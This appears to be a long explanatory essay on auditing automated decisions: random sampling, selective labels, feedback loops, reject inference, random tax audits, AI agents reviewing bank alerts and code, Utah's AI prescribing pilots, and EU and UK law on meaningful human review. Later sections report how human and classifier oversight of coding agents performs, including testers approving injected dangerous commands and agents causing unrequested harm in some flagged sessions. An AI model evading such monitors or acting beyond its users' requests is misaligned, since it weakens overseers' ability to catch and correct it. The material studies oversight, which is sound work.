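Traditional Medicare's Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) program audits a random sample of claims, whether or not anyone doubted them. Fierce Healthcare reports an improper payment rate of 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year, down from 7.66 percent, or $31.7 billion, a year earlier. Such an audit can also show where the errors are. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate fell from 17.2 to 11.8 percent, according to *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025*, a notice from the nursing home industry association AHCA/NCAL.

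The figure estimates improper payments, not fraud. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, defines an improper payment as one that breaks Medicare's rules or lacks enough information to show whether it was proper. A missing record can therefore make a payment improper even if the patient needed the treatment. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that not all improper payments result from fraud or abuse. The audit can also miss fraud. A clinic that bills for visits that never happened and writes convincing notes may pass, because even in a random sample, reviewers find only the problems they can recognize.

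Social media companies sample views instead of cases, so a post with a million views is 5,000 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 200. Meta uses this method to estimate, for example, that 0.2 percent of Facebook views go to violent content. This is a sensible way to measure how much harmful material people see, but the number of harmful posts that the software missed could double without much effect on the estimate if few people saw them. The video mocking a former colleague would almost never enter the sample. Companies can review tens of thousands of sampled views because judging a post usually takes less time than investigating a bank customer.

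In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search a million documents for the relevant ones, and software ranks them so that lawyers can review only the most promising. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, the lawyers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents they set aside. Suppose they review 200,000 documents and find 90,000 relevant ones. They then read 1,500 of the other 800,000 and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1 percent. That implies they missed about 8,000, so the search found about 92 percent of the relevant documents. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 87 and 95 percent.

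A very poor search can have the same elusion rate if relevant documents are rare. If the reviewers had found only 2,000 relevant documents and missed 8,000, they would have found just 20 percent of the total. Banks risk the same mistake when they judge a threshold by its false omission rate, their name for elusion. Within a narrow band, managers can use this rate to estimate how many reports they would get by reading more cases, but it is a poor measure of the system as a whole. At the bank with 10 million transactions, the false omission rate is 0.002 percent even though the software misses a fifth of the suspicious ones. If the bank flagged nothing, the rate would still be only 0.01 percent.

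## What the flagging system learns from its reviewers

Many organizations train their flagging software on cases that their staff have already decided, as DNB did when it built a model to predict which transactions it would report. The cases the software misses therefore affect its next version too, because the bank has no correct answer for them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have come back for a hearing only if the judge released him.

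### Known and unknown outcomes

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem in one line:

Y = Z × Y*

Y* is a case's true status, 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is harmless. Z is 1 if the organization sees the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Y is the recorded status, so a zero can mean either that the case was harmless or that nobody looked.

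A model trained only on cases with known outcomes estimates P(Y* = 1 | X, Z = 1), the chance that a case with recorded features X is bad, given that someone selected it. The organization needs P(Y* = 1 | X), the chance that a case with those features is bad, whether or not anyone selected it.

Suppose a bank's cashiers refer 100 customers who each deposited $9,000 in cash and seemed nervous, and 50 of the referrals lead to a report. Nobody examines another 20,000 customers who deposited the same amount. If the data don't record nervousness, a model trained on the referrals will rate every $9,000 deposit as 50 percent likely to be suspicious. If the bank instead counts the unexamined deposits as harmless, the model will put the chance at 0.25 percent. The true rate is probably in between. The 50 percent figure would be right for everyone only if, among customers with the same recorded facts,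 the cashiers' choices were unrelated to guilt. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random".

Banks looking for money laundering and agencies looking for welfare fraud learn the truth only about cases they check, while lenders and payment processors learn it only about cases they approve, since a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the US lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16 percent. The default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2 percent, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 89 percent, if none would have.

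### Extra checks that justify themselves

Suppose a welfare agency checks a total of 200 families a month across two towns, Ashby and Barton, and 10 percent of the families in each town are overpaid. Because of an old complaint, the agency starts with 110 checks in Ashby. Each month, its software moves 20 checks to the town where officials found more overpayments.

| Month | Checks in Ashby | Checks in Barton | Found in Ashby | Found in Barton |
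|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 170 | 30 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | 190 | 10 | 19 | 1 |

After five months, the records show 75 overpayments in Ashby and 25 in Barton, although the towns are identical. Every finding is correct, so an auditor who reread the files would find no mistakes. The agency could discover the problem by dividing each town's overpayments by the number of checks done there, which gives 10 percent for both.

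A gentler rule would divide the checks in proportion to past findings. On average, the agency would keep making 110 checks in Ashby and 90 in Barton, and would never learn that the towns were the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this rule for police patrols, using an urn of red and black balls, one color for each neighborhood. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that color.

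If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one neighborhood and an 11 percent chance in the other, the police eventually send every patrol to the second, which should get about 52 percent of them in proportion to crime. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, one neighborhood should have received 57 percent of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

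Crime reports from residents reduced this effect but did not remove it. Calls from fraud victims can correct a fraud model in the same way, but a money-laundering model gets few such reports.

Ensign and colleagues correct the data before they reach the model. If the police visit one neighborhood 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the researchers discard 90 percent of the crimes discovered in the first and 10 percent of those discovered in the second. The remaining records reflect the true ratio of crime between the two neighborhoods. The researchers could also keep every record and weight it by one divided by the chance of a visit, a method that survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In simulations, the correction brought both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the true ratio, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

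The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that every area has some chance of a visit. An exception queue with a fixed threshold violates the second assumption, because cases below the threshold have no chance of review. If the agency made all 200 checks in Ashby, it would have no findings from Barton to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on this kind of data, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

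### Hurried closures as training data

When people do check a case, the model learns their opinion of it, which may be wrong. Suppose a bank's software flags 1,000 accounts a month because money leaves them within hours of arriving, and 100 of them are used to launder money. Analysts have twenty minutes per alert and report 80 of those 100. The bank retrains its model on these decisions and sets it to flag any activity with at least a 5 percent chance of leading to a report. Analysts reported 80 of 1,000 accounts with this pattern, or 8 percent, so the software keeps flagging it.

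Then a backlog builds up, the analysts get five minutes per alert, and they report only 30. The retrained model puts the chance at 3 percent and stops flagging such accounts. From then on, no analyst sees them, so no later decision can correct the error. The bank's precision probably rises, because it has dropped a group of alerts that seldom led to reports.

A model trained on the alerts that Coinbase's contractors cleared would have learned from many inadequate reviews. A bank can estimate how often each kind of alert gets the wrong label by having a second analyst reread a random sample of closures. This is better than discarding the fastest closures, because analysts also close the easiest harmless cases quickly and, as at DNB, the model needs cleared alerts to learn from.

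Reviewers can also confirm the software's mistakes. An official who keeps searching a high-scoring file until a problem turns up gives the model evidence that the score was right. If software drafts the decision and the reviewer accepts it, the model is learning from its own prediction. In the mammogram experiment, many radiologists followed wrong suggestions. If a company trained the next version on their ratings, those errors would enter the training data as expert judgments.

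### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Selective labels also make a new model hard to test. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the same decision system the organization wants to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this with a method called contraction, which relies on some people approving more cases than others.

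Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 flagged payments at random. The lenient one approves 900, of which 45 turn out to be fraudulent. The strict one approves 800, of which 24 are fraudulent. The company takes the lenient reviewer's 900 approved payments, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 100 to which the model gives the highest risk scores. If only 16 frauds remain among the other 800, the model has done better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate. The company can make this comparison without guessing what would have happened to any refused payment.

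The method works even if reviewers notice things that aren't in the data, but only if the company assigns cases at random. Otherwise, the lenient reviewer may have received safer payments. The method also needs many cases, because a difference between 24 and 16 frauds could easily be luck. It can't test a model that approves more than the lenient reviewer did, and it provides no information about payments that the software blocked before any reviewer saw them.

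*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to put limits on the true risk. In the example, between 45 and 145 of the lenient reviewer's 1,000 payments were fraudulent, depending on how many of the 100 refused ones were. For the strict reviewer, the range is 24 to 224. Because both received payments at random, the narrower range also applies to the strict reviewer's payments, apart from sampling error.

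A company can also train its system on cases where its experts nearly always agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers child-abuse hotlines, where the agency learns the outcome only if a worker decides to investigate. Its method adds the workers' consistent decisions to the known outcomes as training data. In simulations, it gave the best results in every setting except the one where it is known to fail. Agreement is a poor guide when everyone follows the same bad rule; Robodebt's staff, for example, would have agreed about thousands of debts that did not exist.

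### Guessing what rejected customers would have done

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method assumes that all of them would have defaulted. Other methods use the current model to predict who would have defaulted, which risks carrying its mistakes into the next model.

Most researchers can't tell whether these methods work, because they too have outcomes only for approved loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could check because Monedo, an online lender where several of them had worked, had approved some loans at random. They used these loans to test models built on Monedo's ordinary loans. Their own method labels only some of the rejected applications and uses one model for the labeling and another for the final scores.

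| Treatment of rejected applicants | Default rate among loans the model would approve |
|---|---|
| Count all of them as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 22.1% |

The best method cut the default rate by less than two percentage points, and Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference can improve scoring only modestly. They gained more by accounting for rejected applicants when testing models. A test on approved loans alone typically misjudged a model's ability to rank applicants by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A test that also used rough estimates of the rejected applicants' risk was off by only 0.01. Using the second test to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8 percent.

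*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It re-examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom later defaulted, and concludes that the bank's data can't identify the bias that reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that if a lender keeps retraining on inferred outcomes, accuracy can rise while the share of defaulters the model catches collapses. High accuracy means little here because a model that predicted no defaults would be correct for about 96 percent of the German bank's approved borrowers and catch none of the 169 defaulters.

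In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud model for eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. A language model wrote the formula that rewarded the fraud model for good decisions. For blocked payments, which have no known outcome, the formula relied mainly on eBay's newest risk score.

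In a test on payments from April to July 2026, 55 percent of the money the model blocked was fraudulent when it was set to catch 80 percent of fraud by value, compared with 47 percent for eBay's production score. Over three settings, the model beat the production score by an average of 6.8 percentage points. Only 3.4 of those points came from adding blocked payments to the training data, since a similar model trained without them gained the rest.

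The test replayed past payments and could count only those with a known outcome, which the older system had approved. It therefore doesn't show whether the new model judges the payments that the older system blocked any better. Training on the blocked payments was also partly circular, because it used eBay's own score in place of the unknown outcomes. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the resulting rewards as true labels.

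*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for Coinbase that revises its blocking rules every week. The system estimates how many blocks are wrong from payments that scored just below the blocking level and went through. Banks use below-the-line testing in a similar way to look for misses. In a replay of 16,140 payments with the best-performing language model, the weekly revisions raised the share of fraud caught, measured by value, by 19 percentage points and precision by 5 points. Tan and colleagues think the share of fraud caught rose more because the system has direct evidence of missed fraud but has to estimate wrong blocks.

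Each new rule also becomes harder to judge once it is in use, because the payments it blocks have no outcomes. The system therefore re-tests every rule weekly, but drops one only if the remaining evidence is strongly against it.

### Letting some blocked payments through

A company can get the missing outcomes directly by approving some cases it would normally refuse. Suppose a payment company lets through a random 500 of the 10,000 payments it would otherwise block each month. If 150 of these turn out to be fraudulent and 350 legitimate, the company can estimate that about 3,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and 7,000 were legitimate, since each sampled payment represents 20. Allowing for sampling error, the fraudulent share is between 26 and 34 percent. Merchants who now guess how often they turn away good customers could measure it instead.

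The company can then add the 500 payments to its training data with a weight of 20 each. At $500 per fraud, the 150 fraudulent ones cost $75,000. If refusing a good customer costs $100, approving the 350 good ones saves $35,000, for a net cost of $40,000. The company could reduce this cost by running the test for one month a year, or by releasing fewer large payments. If it released 5 percent of small payments and 0.5 percent of large ones, each large one would count 200 times. The estimate would then be less reliable, because a single extra fraud among the large payments would add 200 to the estimated number of frauds.

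The weights are correct because the company itself set the chance of release. Weights estimated from people's past decisions are much less reliable. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated patients whose chance of a heart test depended partly on a factor missing from the data. Reweighting by the recorded facts did not remove the distortion, because the correction has to account for everything that drove the testing. Loan officers cause the same problem when they reject applicants over a court judgment that the scoring model doesn't include. Reviewers are valuable partly because they notice such things, so a company that wants to learn from them should have them record their reasons.

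Organizations that learn only from the cases they check can randomize which cases those are. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the claims most likely to be fraudulent may never learn the true pattern of fraud. It would learn more by choosing claims purely at random, but it would catch little fraud. The paper proposes a compromise in which the insurer selects claims at random, in proportion to their estimated risk. A claim rated at 20 percent would be ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2 percent, but either could be selected.

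### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random checks for years. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, sampling different income groups at different rates, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also uses these audits to train the risk score that helps it choose returns for ordinary audits. It doesn't train the score on the ordinary audits, so it avoids the feedback loop in the example of the imaginary welfare agency.

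Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both raise money and measure evasion. Working with the IRS, they tested different methods on its random audits from 2006 to 2014, using each to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Each method chose at random for the first two years and received audit results after a delay. The mixed method sorts returns into bands by predicted unreported tax, draws more from the high bands but some from every band, and weights the results to account for the uneven sampling.

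| Method | Unreported tax found | Average bias in the estimate of unreported tax | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

The mixed method found about 5 percent less money than always choosing the highest predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. It also almost eliminated the bias. However, its individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from entirely random audits. The IRS could reduce this variation by giving up a little more revenue.

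Always auditing the tax returns with the highest predictions raised the most money, so the feedback loop did not ruin the model as it did in the police simulations. The test may have been unusually favorable, because the returns came from a random sample and the model started with two years of random audits. Henderson and colleagues caution that explicit random checks may matter more in a larger population. Even in this test, the model's estimate of evasion was off by 16 percent on average.

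### Who bears the cost of learning

Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. In the IRS test, 600 entirely random audits would have burdened about 319 people who owed little or nothing, compared with 219 for audits of the highest predictions and about 226 for the mixed method. The objection is therefore much weaker against a program that randomizes only some of its audits. Without any random audits, the burden would fall on people the model already flags, and the IRS would have little chance to find out where the model was wrong about everyone else.

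Letting probable fraud through as a test is harder to defend. The test is a business expense if the company pays for the loss, but a bank that left the customer to bear it would be experimenting with that person's savings. In such tests, a bank should release only payments whose losses it will refund, and none that the law forbids, such as transfers to terrorists. Refunds don't solve the problem for loans, because a borrower who gets a loan at random and can't repay it still has the debt.

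Blocking everything also harms people, such as the 7,000 legitimate customers a month in the payment example, and without a test the company wouldn't know how many legitimate customers it was blocking. Random checks on welfare recipients are easier to justify than random releases, as long as the agency keeps paying the family during the check.

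## AI agents as reviewers and as the workers under review

Some banks that train software on their analysts' decisions now use AI agents to do part of the analysts' work. An agent can open a customer's records, search the news, write up its findings and recommend whether to close an alert or pass it to a specialist. Other agents do an organization's ordinary work, such as writing code, and people have to find time to check it.

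### Agents that close alerts

Bretton AI (2026), which sells such agents to banks, assigns high-volume first reviews to the agents and leaves complex, escalated cases to people. According to its profile in G2's *Bretton AI Reviews*, the agents have completed over 1.2 million financial-crime investigations and saved more than 195,000 hours of manual work, or about ten minutes per case. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says in Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026) that agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. If the bank with 10 million transactions a month did as well, it would need 130 analysts instead of 259.

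In a survey by the research firm Chartis, one in three banks had fully deployed AI for fraud prevention and over 20 percent had done so for money-laundering monitoring, though most of this was older machine learning. By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review. Insurers' software approves many requests without a nurse or doctor seeing them.

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) also reports Bretton AI's test of 14 leading AI models on first-line money-laundering alerts. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate it and wrote an accurate, defensible record. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 percent of the 79 cases. Across all the models, 65 percent of attempts matched the human analysts' decision, but only 28 percent also met the standard for the record. The average pass rate fell to 13 percent in cases involving ten or more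 other parties.

Bretton AI has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough by themselves. The test also treats the analysts' decisions as correct, and Randall gives no pass rate for people. Coinbase's human contractors failed more than half of their quality checks, so a score of 43 percent does not prove that a bank would do better with people.

It is more worrying that eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. A specialist can still close a harmless case that was escalated, but nobody sees a wrongly closed alert unless the bank samples closed alerts.

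### Two filters with the same blind spots

A bank could have a second agent reread everything the first one closed. Suppose the first agent wrongly closes 20 percent of the bank's 800 true alerts, or 160. The second agent also misses 20 percent of true alerts when the bank tests it alone. If *m* is the share that the first agent misses and *q* is the chance that the second agent also misses one of those cases, then

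share missed by both = m × q

If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, *q* is 20 percent, so together they miss 4 percent of the true alerts, or 32. If they miss the same alerts, *q* is 100 percent and they still miss 160, so the second review catches nothing the first one missed. Each agent's own test score is the same in both cases, so the bank has to compare the two agents' mistakes case by case to find out how much the second agent helps.

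The results for the 14 models suggest that their failures overlap heavily. On 24 of the 79 cases, all 14 models failed. If their failures had been unrelated, the chance of all 14 failing a given case would have been about 0.72¹⁴, or 1 percent, which works out to less than one of the 79 cases. Some cases are harder than others, and the expected answer may occasionally be wrong. But the tested models came from several companies, so a bank can't count on a second supplier to catch what the first one misses.

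A second check is more likely to help if it uses different information than the first, such as police inquiries or referrals from cashiers. A person who reads only the agent's summary of a case will probably miss whatever the agent left out, and automation bias makes them even more likely to agree with the agent.

The second check also has to cover the cases that the first one cleared. At this bank, the flagging software misses 200 of the 1,000 suspicious transactions, and the first agent wrongly closes another 160. People review only the remaining 640, so they cannot catch the other 360, however careful they are.

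### Agents that ask for help

Unlike a suspicious payment, an AI agent can request its own review by stopping to ask when it is unsure what its user wants. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, examined millions of interactions with agents, including sessions with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it, according to AI Agent Economy's blog post about the study, *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

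This is close to the machine partner that Dekker and Woods wanted, one that tells its supervisor when it is having difficulty. An agent in the middle of a task may have information about ambiguities that a separate flagging system lacks, but it asks for help only when it registers a doubt. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong and asks for help with 100, including 30 of those 50. A person can correct the 30, but the agent treated the other 20 as finished. A separate rule, such as one that flags every command that deletes data, could catch some of these, however confident the agent was.

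A manager can change the threshold of a separate flagging system and test the cases below it, but an agent's readiness to ask for help depends on its training and may change with the next version of the model. An organization that relies on agents to ask therefore needs to check a sample of the tasks on which they didn't.

### How people approve an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required the user to approve each action, which is level 5 on the scale of automation. Users could turn all approvals off. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used Claude Code at least 750 times did so in more than 40 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki of the February study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

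These users moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a reasonable response to a tool they have learned to trust. Anthropic points out that some may have just changed a default setting they never liked. The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are paying closer attention, because a user who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to take an action but reject 39 percent of its plans. Most actions are harmless and deserve approval, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. A plan also gives users more to disagree with, since it covers the whole task and comes before the work starts.

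To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Alarm fatigue and the rarity of real danger would both predict such a decline. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

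The human testers also added little as a second filter. They caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Using both filters would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The company was testing its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own work was at risk, and programmers might read more carefully when a command could destroy their work. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. An AI model also graded the harm, so any damage that both the safety system and the grader overlooked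 is missing from the comparison.

By June 2026, about 48 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had created rules that let it run any or nearly any command without asking. For them, the realistic alternative to the classifier was often no check at all. On August 14, Anthropic began making the classifier the default on several of its plans. Actions it classifies as safe now go ahead, and when it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

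### Twice as much code to review

Someone has to judge the finished code as well as approve single commands. In software companies, a programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

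The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts per 100 pull requests submitted in early 2025.

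| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated review made up for much of this, as its coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. By then, AI was writing about 90 percent of them. If AI reviewers overlook the same mistakes as AI authors, automated review is a weaker check than its coverage suggests, but He and colleagues did not test for that.

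The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a poor measure of whether the reviews worked, because they happen only if someone notices a problem and undoes the change instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security hole leads to no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

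The evidence on bug fixes is more mixed. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised each developer's bug fixes 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison was coarse. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers closely read a random sample of finished changes, including those that only software had reviewed, and by tracing outages back to the changes that caused them.

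The heaviest users of agents in public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,100 code repositories from organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Fan-out, the number of agents such a person can keep running, does not measure whether anyone reads the agents' work.

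### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review gradually. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized an AI system to prescribe acne treatments to adults through an app. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their face, and the system chooses from preapproved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians will review the system's work in three stages.

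| Patients | Review by physicians | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the patient gets the prescription | 5 |
| Up to 500 | Every prescription, afterward | 7 |
| Later patients | A sample, afterward | 7 or 8 |

Accounts of Utah's AI prescribing pilot differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) draws on the company's description, in which two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, a physician then reviews every case at least weekly, and finally a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

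Before each reduction in review, the system must reach 95 percent agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement test is fairly demanding, since a system whose prescriptions physicians accepted only 90 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of scoring 95 percent or better on 100 patients. The safety test is much weaker at this size. A serious reaction that affected 1 patient in 200 would have a 61 percent chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients, and an 8 percent chance of not appearing among 500. It is reasonable to accept that uncertainty for mild acne creams, but a test this small would not be enough for more dangerous drugs.

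Physicians who see the system's treatment choice first may also agree with it too readily, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. The state could get a better measure by having some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. With two physicians per patient, the state could also compare how often they agree with the system and how often they agree with each other.

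In the final stage, a physician will also review every case with an escalation or a side effect. The random sample covers cases with neither, but it can miss rare mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a 10 percent sample has a 35 percent chance of containing none of them.

The reviewers' independence matters too. Nolla's chief medical advisor is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. The first results relied on reviews by the company's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians with no stake in the product could reread part of the sample at little cost.

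Doctronic's system must pass to a physician any case that falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. Ordinary software could enforce a ban on controlled drugs, but the AI itself may have to recognize that a case is complex, so the escalation rule depends partly on the AI's judgment. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it does not show whether the later phases, which have less review, will be safe. Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor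 at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs federal review before patients use it.

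## How to tell real review from nominal review

Utah officials defended an AI prescribing pilot by pointing out that a physician still approved every renewal. Cigna and HMRC gave similar answers when critics questioned their decisions. A person's approval can be a careful second judgment or just a click, and in Europe, whether an organization has broken the law can depend on which it was.

### What the law counts as human involvement

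Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

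A company avoids the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so it has a reason to add a reviewer for show. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU regulators' warning that companies cannot get around Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found these reviews "only a symbolic act", as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. In a much larger case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for deactivations between 2018 and 2022, and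 Uber has appealed. That case is less informative about weak review, because CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, describes a complete absence of human intervention.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay, and banks use this score to decide on loans. The court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores might be making the decision itself if its customers' reviewers nearly always follow the scores.

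Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This could be a harder standard to meet, because a reviewer may consider every case honestly without improving the decisions. The requirement does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

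Britain loosened its rules in February 2026 and now allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organization provides safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, involvement is meaningful only if a trained person considers the relevant data in every case, not just a sample, and has the authority to change the result before it takes effect. The later stages of Utah's prescribing pilot, in which physicians read prescriptions only afterward, would therefore count as solely automated if British law covered them. The ICO still listed its guidance as forthcoming in November 2026.

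In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it contacted thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions. In its case study, a manager reads the answers of candidates the software rates "green" but only glances at the "red" candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

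These laws and rulings have most of five conditions for real review in common. The British list leaves out how much time a reviewer has, but the Dutch guidance covers workload.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A review that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
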